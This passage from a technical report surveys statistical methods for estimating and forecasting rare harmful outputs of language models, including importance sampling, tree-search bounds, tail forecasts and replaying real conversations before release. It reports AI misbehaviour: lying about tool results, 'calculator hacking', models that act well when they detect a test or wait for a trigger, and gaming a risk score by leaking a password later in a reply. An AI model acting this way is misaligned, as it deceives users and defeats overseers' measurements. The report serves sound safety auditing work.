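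That evidence doesn't extend far below 1 in 10,000, because the reference figures come from only 10,000 answers each. The comparison also leaves out requests that produced no harmful answers. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one. If it does, its reference figure is at least ten times too high; otherwise, it is left out. The method also returns much smaller figures, including 5 in a trillion for a request to Phi-4, but 10,000 answers are too few to check them.

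They also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they used 20 harmless but leading questions and steered the model towards the trait. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, the rarer trait. The questions were chosen to bring out the behaviour because ordinary questions would have triggered it too rarely to provide a reference figure, so the method's accuracy on everyday traffic is unknown.

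Steering requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside auditor of a closed service can't use this method without the provider's help. For conversations, Angell and colleagues suggest multiplying the importance weights across the model's turns and simulating the user's replies, but they tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering.

### Copying promising answers

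In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a proposal model. They periodically move their sampling budget towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event.

In general, copying a partial answer divides its weight among the copies. In the earlier example, the model starts one reply in 5,000 with an odd token, after which half the replies are harmful. If a program samples 5,000 openings and the odd token appears once, it can make 100 copies of that opening and let the model finish each one separately. About 50 turn out harmful. Each counts as 1/100 of a reply, so the estimate is 0.5 harmful replies in 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Copying helps only once the rare opening has appeared, and with only 500 openings the program would miss the odd token 90% of the time.

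Liu and colleagues report that the method makes estimates on safety tasks more efficient and reliable than plain sampling does, for small and large models. It has no proposal model whose blind spots it could inherit, but its rule for picking promising partial answers may still miss unfamiliar routes to harm.

### Extending a trend to the deployed model

Logit path extrapolation, introduced in May 2026, also starts from a less safe version of the target but makes no use of weights. At each token, it blends the two models' scores:

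blended score = α × target + (1 − α) × unsafe version.

The program runs the unsafe version at α = 0 and the target at α = 1. The auditor measures the rate of harmful answers at several values of α where they are still common, plots the logarithm of the rate against α, fits a straight line and extends it to α = 1. For example, rates of 10% at 0.5, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.9 give an estimate of about 1 in 3,200 for the target.

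A straight line is a reasonable first guess. When only two tokens can come next, the logarithm of the odds between them changes exactly linearly with α, and for a rare token the odds nearly equal the probability. This linearity isn't guaranteed for a whole answer. The method's developers found it empirically, in rates below 50%, and caution that it may not hold elsewhere. If the auditor in the example has no measurements beyond α = 0.7 and the slope halves from there, the true rate is nearly six times the estimate.

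The developers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the refusal direction removed. They tried to predict which harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 would get at least one compliant answer in 100,000. The method predicted this as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling did.

The 30-fold saving measures how well the method ranks requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues report. A method could rank requests perfectly even if every estimated rate were ten times too low. The importance sampling in the 30-fold comparison also drew its answers from the fully unsafe version, without mixing or switching. Neither approach makes a mistake, such as the medical model confusing two drug names, easier to find if the unsafe version makes it no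 more often than the target does.

### Rare inputs to a deterministic model

When a service uses repeatable greedy decoding, the auditor has to estimate the share of queries that always get a harmful answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes an experiment on this problem by Wu and Hilton (2024). They asked how often a random input would cause a rare event, which they defined as the model choosing one particular next token.

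"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight simple input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words. For each distribution, it picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,000 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling has only a 6% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event.

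Two of the methods search for inputs that trigger the target token and then reweight them. One uses gradients to find which tokens at each position would raise the target token's score, and samples those more often. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target token a high score. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because their behaviour depends more on combinations of tokens.

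The alternative, activation extrapolation, can estimate the rate without finding a triggering input. It records the model's internal activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target token. Suppose the token needs an extreme value in both parts, and each occurs in 1 input in 10,000. In 65,000 inputs, the auditor would see about six or seven extreme values of each part but almost certainly never both together. The combinations would still give an estimate of about 1 in 100 million.

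That estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. If the same unusual inputs produce extreme values in both parts, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000.

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, the input searches were the most accurate, and activation extrapolation still beat plain sampling. That ranking depended on how they scored the estimates. Their measure of error was

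loss = true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the input searches often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An auditor can't do this, because they don't know the true probabilities.

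In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the measure with one that needs no adjustment. For a true probability q and an estimate e, it is

loss = ∫ (from q to e) (t − q) / (t + ε)ᵃ dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent a sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. When a is 1.5, the loss penalises both about equally, and higher values penalise underestimates more. Setting a to 2 and ε to 0 gives the earlier formula.

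On the same benchmark without the adjustment, the input searches often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and gave estimates of zero. Activation extrapolation became the strongest existing method, although it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

Parulekar and Liu also added a method that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. It draws a population of activations from a fitted distribution and discards those furthest from producing the target token. Then it copies the rest, varies them slightly and repeats. If one activation in ten survives each of eight rounds, the estimate is (1/10)⁸, or 1 in 100 million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, activation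 extrapolation did best because its errors were usually overestimates.

For an auditor deciding whether to grant a certificate, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. This favours the method that estimates too high, although an auditor using it will also reject more good models. The new method's underestimates were sometimes severe, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit between the assumed and real distributions of activations. No available method gives estimates that are both accurate and reliably cautious, even for single tokens from models with four layers or fewer. The Alignment Research Center itself calls the single-token setting unrealistic, because a filter could block a dangerous token.

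### Estimating risk without finding an example

More broadly, the Alignment Research Center prefers activation-based methods because the probability of a behaviour is sometimes easy to estimate even when nobody can find an input that triggers it. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. Finding an input that produces one chosen 256-bit string is infeasible, but someone who understands how the function works can immediately estimate that a random input has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing it.

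The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies this reasoning to AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Testers may never find the input that triggers one, because users try things the testers didn't think of, attackers may try harder than the testers, and a deceptive model might behave well whenever an input looks like a test. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An auditor who could see the relevant mechanism inside the model might estimate the danger without reproducing the trigger.

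In the centre's example, a detector flags an action as catastrophic only when 20 internal quantities are all too large at once. If each is too large on 1% of inputs, and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. The auditor can estimate this from examples of each quantity being too large, without ever seeing all 20 too large together. But if a single cause makes all 20 too large on the same inputs, the true probability is 1%.

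The centre acknowledges this problem and gives a simple example. In it, a network's first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer calculates the same function again and checks that the results match, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time and can't follow the function will treat the results as two independent coin flips and estimate the chance of a match at 50%.

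The method also needs a detector that recognises catastrophic actions, and a capable model might find actions that the detector couldn't catch. The estimate applies only to the chosen input distribution, so it can miss a model that is waiting for an event the testers can't imitate. Accurate estimates are also computationally infeasible in general. The centre replies that they needn't be accurate, because a model that sometimes decides to cause harm would do so far more often than one that could only do it by accident. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of a thousand would still be valuable if testers could use it to tell those two models apart.

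That is a sensible goal for detecting deception, but it isn't enough for a certificate with a numerical limit. The centre's early methods had also failed to beat importance sampling. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former researcher at the centre explains why they lost confidence in the programme after working on it for more than a year. Someone who has since returned to the centre replied that its answers to most of the questions raised in that piece are much clearer and easier to prove wrong in 2026 than they were in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting.

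### Lower bounds from the tree of possible answers

An auditor who can see the token probabilities can also calculate bounds that hold with certainty, without a confidence bound's 5% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. A model's possible answers to a query form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Different complete answers can't occur in the same draw, so their probabilities add up, and the total for the harmful answers found so far is a lower bound on the harm probability.

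Nazeri and colleagues can count whole branches at once because they assume that a harmful answer stays harmful. Suppose a reply starts with an unlikely token, with a probability of 1 in 5,000, and there is a 30% chance that the next few words are ones that make it harmful. The probability of harm is then at least 6 in 100,000, however the reply ends. To find such branches, the program compares the model's activations with a direction calculated from 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. It repeatedly extends the partial answer that best combines high probability with resemblance to the harmful responses. A poor direction wastes computing time and leaves the lower bound low, but it can't make the bound wrong.

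The experiment used four dangerous requests and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens for each combination of settings. The table compares the largest lower bound for each request with the 95% upper bound from plain sampling under the same budget and settings.

| Model and request | Lower bound from the tree | Upper bound from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, request 1 | 3 in 100 trillion | 28% |
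| Llama 3.2 3B, request 2 | 6 in 10 million | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, request 3 | 4 in 100 million | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, request 4 | 1.3 in a million | 10% |

Plain sampling found no harmful answers in these tests, but the tree search proved that they were possible in every case. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found for request 2 that the model can't be certified as safe. That follows only if the certificate allows no harm at all. None of these bounds exceeds even a limit of 1 in 100,000 for that request. If all 2.5 billion daily messages to ChatGPT were request 1, the bound for Phi-4 would guarantee only that a harmful answer occurs at least once every 36 years on average.

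A lower bound on the rate can show that a model exceeds a limit, but not that it stays within the limit. For request 1, the lower bound is 3 in 100 trillion, while plain sampling only rules out rates above 28%. A longer search might raise the lower bound, but if the bound stopped rising, the auditor couldn't tell whether the search had found all the harmful outputs or was failing to find the rest.

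A lower bound on one query may not be enough even to refuse a certificate, because the medical line's limit is an average over all questions. A lower bound of 6 in 100,000 on one of the 50,000 logged questions proves only that the average harm rate is at least about 1 in 800 million. To show that the average over the logs exceeds 1 in 100,000, the auditor would need lower bounds that add up to more than 0.5. Eight thousand questions with bounds of 6.25 in 100,000 would just reach 0.5, as would one question that gets a dangerous answer half the time.

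The bounds in the table also apply only to models that keep the 10 or 20 most probable tokens at each step, and they may be too high for a model without truncation.

### Adding an upper bound

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also tracks the harmless part of the tree, which gives an upper bound as well. It divides the probability among finished answers that meet a safety rule, branches that have broken the rule, and unfinished branches. The total probability of the branches that have broken the rule is a lower bound on the violation rate. Adding the unfinished branches gives an upper bound, because at worst all of them will break the rule.

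Suppose that the refund agent from the start of the report breaks the rule if it denies the refund. After one model call, the violation rate is at least 1.9%, but it could be as high as 100% because the other three branches might still break the rule. If the program then finds that looking up the order (63.7%) and escalating the case (20.2%) both finish safely, the upper bound falls to 16.1%, which is the 1.9% for denying the refund plus 14.2% for the clarifying question, the only branch still unfinished. The program always extends the most probable unfinished branch because it contributes most to the gap between the bounds.

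The method is most efficient with rules that a program can check on a partial answer, such as "never reveal this email address", because it can drop a branch at the first violation. A rule about the final answer, such as whether a sum is correct, needs an extra check at the end.

Suresh and colleagues tested 12 open models on four tasks, with at most 100 model calls per prompt. They called a prompt risky if they could prove that at least 10% of its answers broke the rule. On six of the models, they compared their method with a simpler one that samples answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. They gave the simpler method about ten times as many model calls.

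| Rule | Longest answer | Risky prompts found by BEAVER | Risky prompts found by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaked email address | 16 tokens | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| No insecure code | 32 tokens | 25.0% | 8.8% |
| No stereotyping | 48 tokens | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| No toxic text | 32 tokens | 10.3% | 4.0% |

The advantage appears once answers are long enough that sampling keeps drawing the same likely ones. But these violations aren't rare, and the comparison covers only methods whose bounds hold with certainty. An auditor willing to accept 95% confidence could find the violations by sampling answers and counting how many break the rule. If a fifth of a prompt's answers break it, 100 samples will usually put the lower confidence bound on the violation rate above 10%.

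A low share of risky prompts also doesn't mean that a model is safe. Phi-4 had no risky prompts on the toxicity task, but the program used an average of 99 of its 100 calls per prompt, so it generally ran out of calls before the bounds closed. To save memory, it also abandons very unlikely branches and counts them as unresolved. On average, these branches held between 2% and 8% of the probability. The upper bound can't fall below the unresolved share, so with even 2% unresolved, the program can't show that a rate is as low as 1 in 100,000.

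Longer answers make a strict upper bound impractical. Suppose a harmless 200-token answer offers a choice between two equally likely words at every fifth token. Those 40 choices create 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, equally likely versions. To prove a violation rate below 1 in 100,000, the program would have to check 99.999% of them, unless it could show that whole branches were safe without completing them. Random sampling needs about 300,000 answers with no violations to establish the same limit at 95% confidence, however many versions there are.

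Combining the methods can still help for a single query. Suresh and colleagues put 50 randomly drawn jailbreak texts in front of one email request to Llama 3.2 3B and found that 29 of the combinations were risky, meaning that each leaks the address at least 10% of the time. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of all such texts that make the request risky is 43.2% to 71.8%. At the same confidence, the average leak rate over all such texts is therefore at least 4.3%, which would be enough to refuse a certificate for them with any lower limit.

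Exact upper bounds are most useful when the decision that matters takes only a few tokens. The medical line could require its model to begin every reply with one of two tokens, one for answering the question and one for passing it to a nurse. A single model call would then give the exact probability that a question goes to the nurse. The auditor could calculate this probability for all 50,000 questions in last quarter's logs with one call each, without sampling any answers.

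## Forecasting from the test to deployment volume

An auditor can measure harm only on the queries in the test, and the deployed service will receive far more. Suppose one in 5,000 questions to the medical line is of a type that the model answers with a dangerous dose half the time. A random test of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of containing none of them, but the 200,000 questions that patients ask in a year will include about 40. Forecasting methods are designed to estimate from a small test how much harm will occur at a larger volume or with a later group of users.

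### A line through the ten worst queries

Jones and colleagues start from the harm probability p of each test query rather than from a count of harmful answers, so they can make a forecast even when no sampled answer was harmful. They convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A harm probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.6, 1 in 100 has −1.5, and 90% has 2.3. The score has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores never leads to a probability above 1.

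They then take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks roughly the top 1 in 1,000 of all queries, and the tenth highest marks the top 1 in 100. Writing S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ, they fit a straight line to these ten points:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To find the score Q(n) that only one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n. The left side becomes −log n, and solving for the score gives

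Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The forecast harm probability is then exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q(n) with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from their line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give it with a plus sign in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

Suppose the line fitted to the medical line's 1,000 test questions runs from a harm probability of 1 in 100 million (10^-8) at the top 1 in 100 to 1 in a million (10^-6) at the top 1 in 1,000. The size of the exponent falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in questions multiplies it by 0.75 again.

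| Number of questions | Forecast harm probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

(Here a is about −8.0 and b about −27.9. With the printed sign, the forecast for 100,000 questions would be 99%.)

If this line holds, the average harm probability over all questions is about 3 in 100 million, far below the medical line's limit of 1 in 100,000. But roughly 95% of that average comes from questions rarer than 1 in 1,000, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the part of the line the auditor never measured.

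Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent values tends towards one of three families. For one of these, the Gumbel, the logarithm of S becomes a straight line far out in the tail, so Jones and colleagues call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. They justify choosing the Gumbel mainly by an analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the main support for the method is its results.

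### How well the line predicted

In the main experiment, a model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that each of four Claude models, two of them base models, would reply to each query with one fixed harmful sentence. This calculation takes one run of the model per query, but it ignores every other wording of the same information. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

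For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −log p, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows their average errors as factors, converted from the logarithmic scale they used.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, ten-score line | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
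| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Of the line's forecasts, 72% came within a factor of ten of the true value, and Jones and colleagues report 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 50-fold average error covers the same forecasts as the line's 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

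Some of this error comes from chance in which test queries are drawn. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the typical error in worst-query risk from about 100-fold to about 20-fold. For behaviour frequency, averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved the error on the logarithmic scale, but an auditor has only one test set.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to a real audit. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a particular keyword. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when the highest value in the test was used as the forecast. However, a query with no harmful answers among its samples has an estimated probability of zero and no usable score. Fitting the line therefore requires at least ten queries that have already produced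 the behaviour, so an auditor whose test produced no harmful answers can't use sampling to make this forecast.

Angell and colleagues avoid that difficulty by estimating the harm probabilities with importance sampling. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, used 30% of them as the test set, and forecast the chance that the highest harm probability among the rest would exceed various thresholds. The forecasts matched the results well, but the task was easy because the "deployment" set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both.

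Jones and colleagues tried deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test. They argue that forecasting to billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, which seems optimistic. The ten scores span one order of magnitude in rarity, and the forecast to 90,000 queries extends the line by about two more. A forecast from 1,000 queries to one day of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic would extend it by more than six. The method also gives no margin of error, so an auditor can't treat its forecast as an upper confidence bound.

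### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the same kind of forecast on real users' messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60, although the volume had grown only eightfold.

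They trace such errors partly to chance in the ten scores, which would make forecasts noisy even if the true tail were straight. With the usual way of placing the points, this noise raises the forecast on average, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The tail can also curve, which makes the forecast too high if the scores level off and too low if they accelerate.

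The most serious cause for an auditor is a kind of query that the test lacks, because the line then describes only the other queries. In the example at the start of this section, 82% of tests would contain none of the questions that the model answers with a dangerous dose half the time, and the other questions' scores may not reveal that they exist. Fitting the line better cannot fix this. The auditor has to search for the missing kind of query or draw a larger test.

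Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose fine-tuning the model until its worst scores fall on the line. In one test, a small model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts used an especially effective kind of attack. This fine-tuning reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold on new passwords, while ordinary safety training reduced it less than 6-fold. A version meant to leave the model almost unchanged reduced the error about 3-fold on toxic WildChat prompts.

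Training a model on a risk score could improve the score without improving the model's behaviour. For example, the model could leak the password in a later part of the reply that the score doesn't cover. To check for this, researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies each from the original and trained versions of a model with 4 billion parameters. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

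### Repeated attempts at the same requests

Volume can also grow because someone repeats the same harmful request. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a method they call SABER to forecast what share of the requests on a list will have produced at least one harmful answer after N attempts each.

They assume that each request has its own chance θ of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A request survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives, for large N,

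share of requests never broken ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. C doesn't depend on N, so the speed of the decline depends only on α.

The parameter α describes how many requests have a chance of success close to zero. When α is small, many requests are nearly immune and the unbroken share falls slowly. At α = 0.1, ten times as many attempts leave 79% of the unbroken requests still unbroken; at α = 0.4 they leave 40%, and at α = 1 only 10%. (One passage by Feng and colleagues has this the wrong way round, associating a small α with rapidly growing risk.)

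The version that worked best for them needs only α and the unbroken share after the n attempts in the test:

unbroken after N = unbroken after n × (n/N)^α.

If 30% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast is 12% after 1,000 attempts and 5% after 10,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true one, had an average error of 12.04 points. If none of the first 100 attempts at a request succeeds, the simpler method wrongly predicts that no later attempt will.

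Errors in percentage points look small when the success rate is close to 100%. In one of the twelve combinations, the forecast was 96.4% and the actual rate was 98.7%. The error is only 2.3 points, but the forecast share of unbroken requests was 3.6%, almost three times the actual 1.3%. An auditor who wants to know how many requests will remain unbroken should look at the unbroken share.

This law is related to the disputed power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their jailbreaking results, in which −log(success rate) falls roughly as a power of N. The two laws agree when the success rate is near 100%, because −log(success rate) then almost equals the unbroken share. They differ at lower success rates, so a line that fits the early attempts under one law may not fit them under the other.

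Neither law has to hold indefinitely. A power law requires the requests' chances of success to be distributed in a particular way near zero, and 100 attempts reveal little about chances far below 1 in 100. If 10% of the requests can never succeed, perhaps because a filter blocks them, the unbroken share will level off at 10%, even if the early results closely followed a curve that forecasts 5%. If every request has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt, almost none will remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts. The fitted α is also specific to the list of requests, the attack, the target and the judge, as Feng and colleagues point out, and changing any of them can change the forecast.

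### How many answers before the first harmful one

A related method, from *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025), gives each prompt its own lower bound on the time to unsafe sampling. This is the number of answers a model gives to the prompt, up to and including the first unsafe one. If each answer has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, the first 105 answers will all be safe with 90% probability, so a 90% lower bound for that prompt would be 106.

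For a new prompt, nobody knows the chance of an unsafe answer. Davidov and colleagues use many sampled answers to other prompts to train a second model, which predicts from the prompt alone a lower bound on how many answers can be sampled before an unsafe one appears. They then correct its predictions on a separate calibration set. They lower the predictions if an unsafe answer appears sooner than predicted on more than 10% of the calibration prompts, and can raise them if this happens on fewer.

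For most prompts, the model would have to generate too many answers before the first unsafe one appeared. Medical trials have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of the trial, and Davidov and colleagues use statistical methods from such trials. They decide in advance, partly at random, which calibration prompts to test up to the predicted number of answers, and skip the rest. Each tested prompt also represents skipped ones, so a prompt with a 1 in 4 chance of selection counts four times.

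For a new prompt drawn at random from the same population, there is about a 90% probability that the first unsafe answer will come no earlier than the bound. This guarantee holds even if the answers to one prompt depend on each other, as they might when a user keeps asking for a new version. It also holds if the predictions are poor, but the bounds are then uninformative.

The correction to the 90% guarantee can be large. With 20,000 calibration prompts, each counting up to ten times, and a 5% chance that the calibration data are misleading, the formula guarantees only 72%.

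The 90% is also an average over all prompts. The guarantee could hold even if the bound were wrong for every question about children's doses, as long as those make up less than 10% of questions. Davidov and colleagues warn against assuming that the 90% still applies to prompts selected for having the highest bounds. So if the medical line let the model answer only the questions with high bounds and sent the rest to a nurse, the operator would need a separate guarantee for the questions the model answers.

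In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million answers by completing 99,442 half-sentences from a public toxicity benchmark, and a classifier labelled the toxic ones. The method came close to its 90% target at every budget tried, while an uncorrected version gave unnecessarily low bounds. The method's bounds never exceeded 2,400 answers. If answers are independent, even a correct bound of 2,400 implies only that the prompt's harm probability is below about 1 in 23,000.

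### Replaying real conversations with a new model

All of these methods forecast how a fixed model will behave over more queries or more answers. A company about to replace one model with another must instead forecast the new model's behaviour when it has real conversations only with the old one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a simple way to use those conversations, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports the tests in detail.

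In one method, researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep each conversation up to that message. They replace the old model's reply with one from the new model. A judge model labels the new replies, and the share with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast. After release, the same judge labels a sample of real traffic, so anyone with access to that traffic can check the forecast. The new model is also less likely to recognise a test because the conversations are ordinary. The next section discusses this problem of test recognition.

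The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

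| Misbehaviour | Old model's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest forecasting error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was for a large fall in the rate, but the rate tripled.

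To find out why the forecasts were wrong, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users were the same, so any gap between the replayed rate and the real rate must come from the replay itself, for example from tools that respond differently. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They had generated the replies with different software from the live service, and they say they have since fixed this.

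Replaying did less well against simpler forecasts than its median error might suggest. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses before the release and revised the forecasts after it, but before looking at the outcomes. Their main hypothesis was that replaying would be more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. It was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories, and the overall result did not support the hypothesis. Replaying did beat forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but this no longer counts as a confirmatory test because they made corrections after seeing the results.

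Replaying did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate than using the old model's rate in 8 of 11 comparisons. These cases matter most to an operator, but nobody can identify them before release, and selecting them guarantees that the old rate is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every one. The results for the direction of such large changes are more persuasive. Across three releases, replaying predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for predictions based on the difficult prompts.

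### The lowest rate that replaying can detect

OpenAI states that its experiments can't measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. This limit fits the sample sizes, since the three earlier releases each supplied about 200,000 conversations. At a true rate of 1 in 200,000, a sample of that size would contain one case on average. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, the same rate would mean 12,500 cases a day.

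Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect any new type appearing at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, the threshold is roughly 1 in 35,000. The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic. Applied to the earlier releases, it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

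Replaying old queries is ordinary counting with a better choice of queries, so the rule of three still applies. Unlike the line through the ten worst queries, it doesn't extrapolate to rarer failures. If the medical line replayed 200,000 old questions with a new model and found no dangerous doses, the upper confidence bound would be 1.5 in 100,000, just above the medical line's limit.

### Tools, public data and changing users

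Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and an untested model with live tools could do real damage. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a judge model compared pairs of real and simulated sessions, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

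Outside auditors cannot access private logs, but they can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with five OpenAI models. Ninety-five percent of the resulting forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the rates in real traffic. Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with recent private data and found average errors of 2.44-fold and 1.75-fold, respectively.

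The public version works best for ordinary conversation. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks as for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the conversations contained at most two user messages, which leaves little chance to see an agent misbehave. An outside auditor could use these conversations to compare two chat models, but not to certify an agent.

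Private logs go out of date too. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. They suggest replaying only the latest conversations, which helps with gradual change but not when a new feature attracts people who want something different.

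### How far each method has been checked

The table compares what each method assumes about the future with the hardest test of it described above.

| Method | Assumption about future use | Furthest check |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the ten worst queries | New queries come from the same population, and the tail stays straight | From 100 queries to 90,000 |
| SABER | Attackers repeat the same requests with the same method | From 100 attempts per request to 1,000 |
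| Time to unsafe sampling | New prompts come from the same population | Up to 2,400 answers per prompt |
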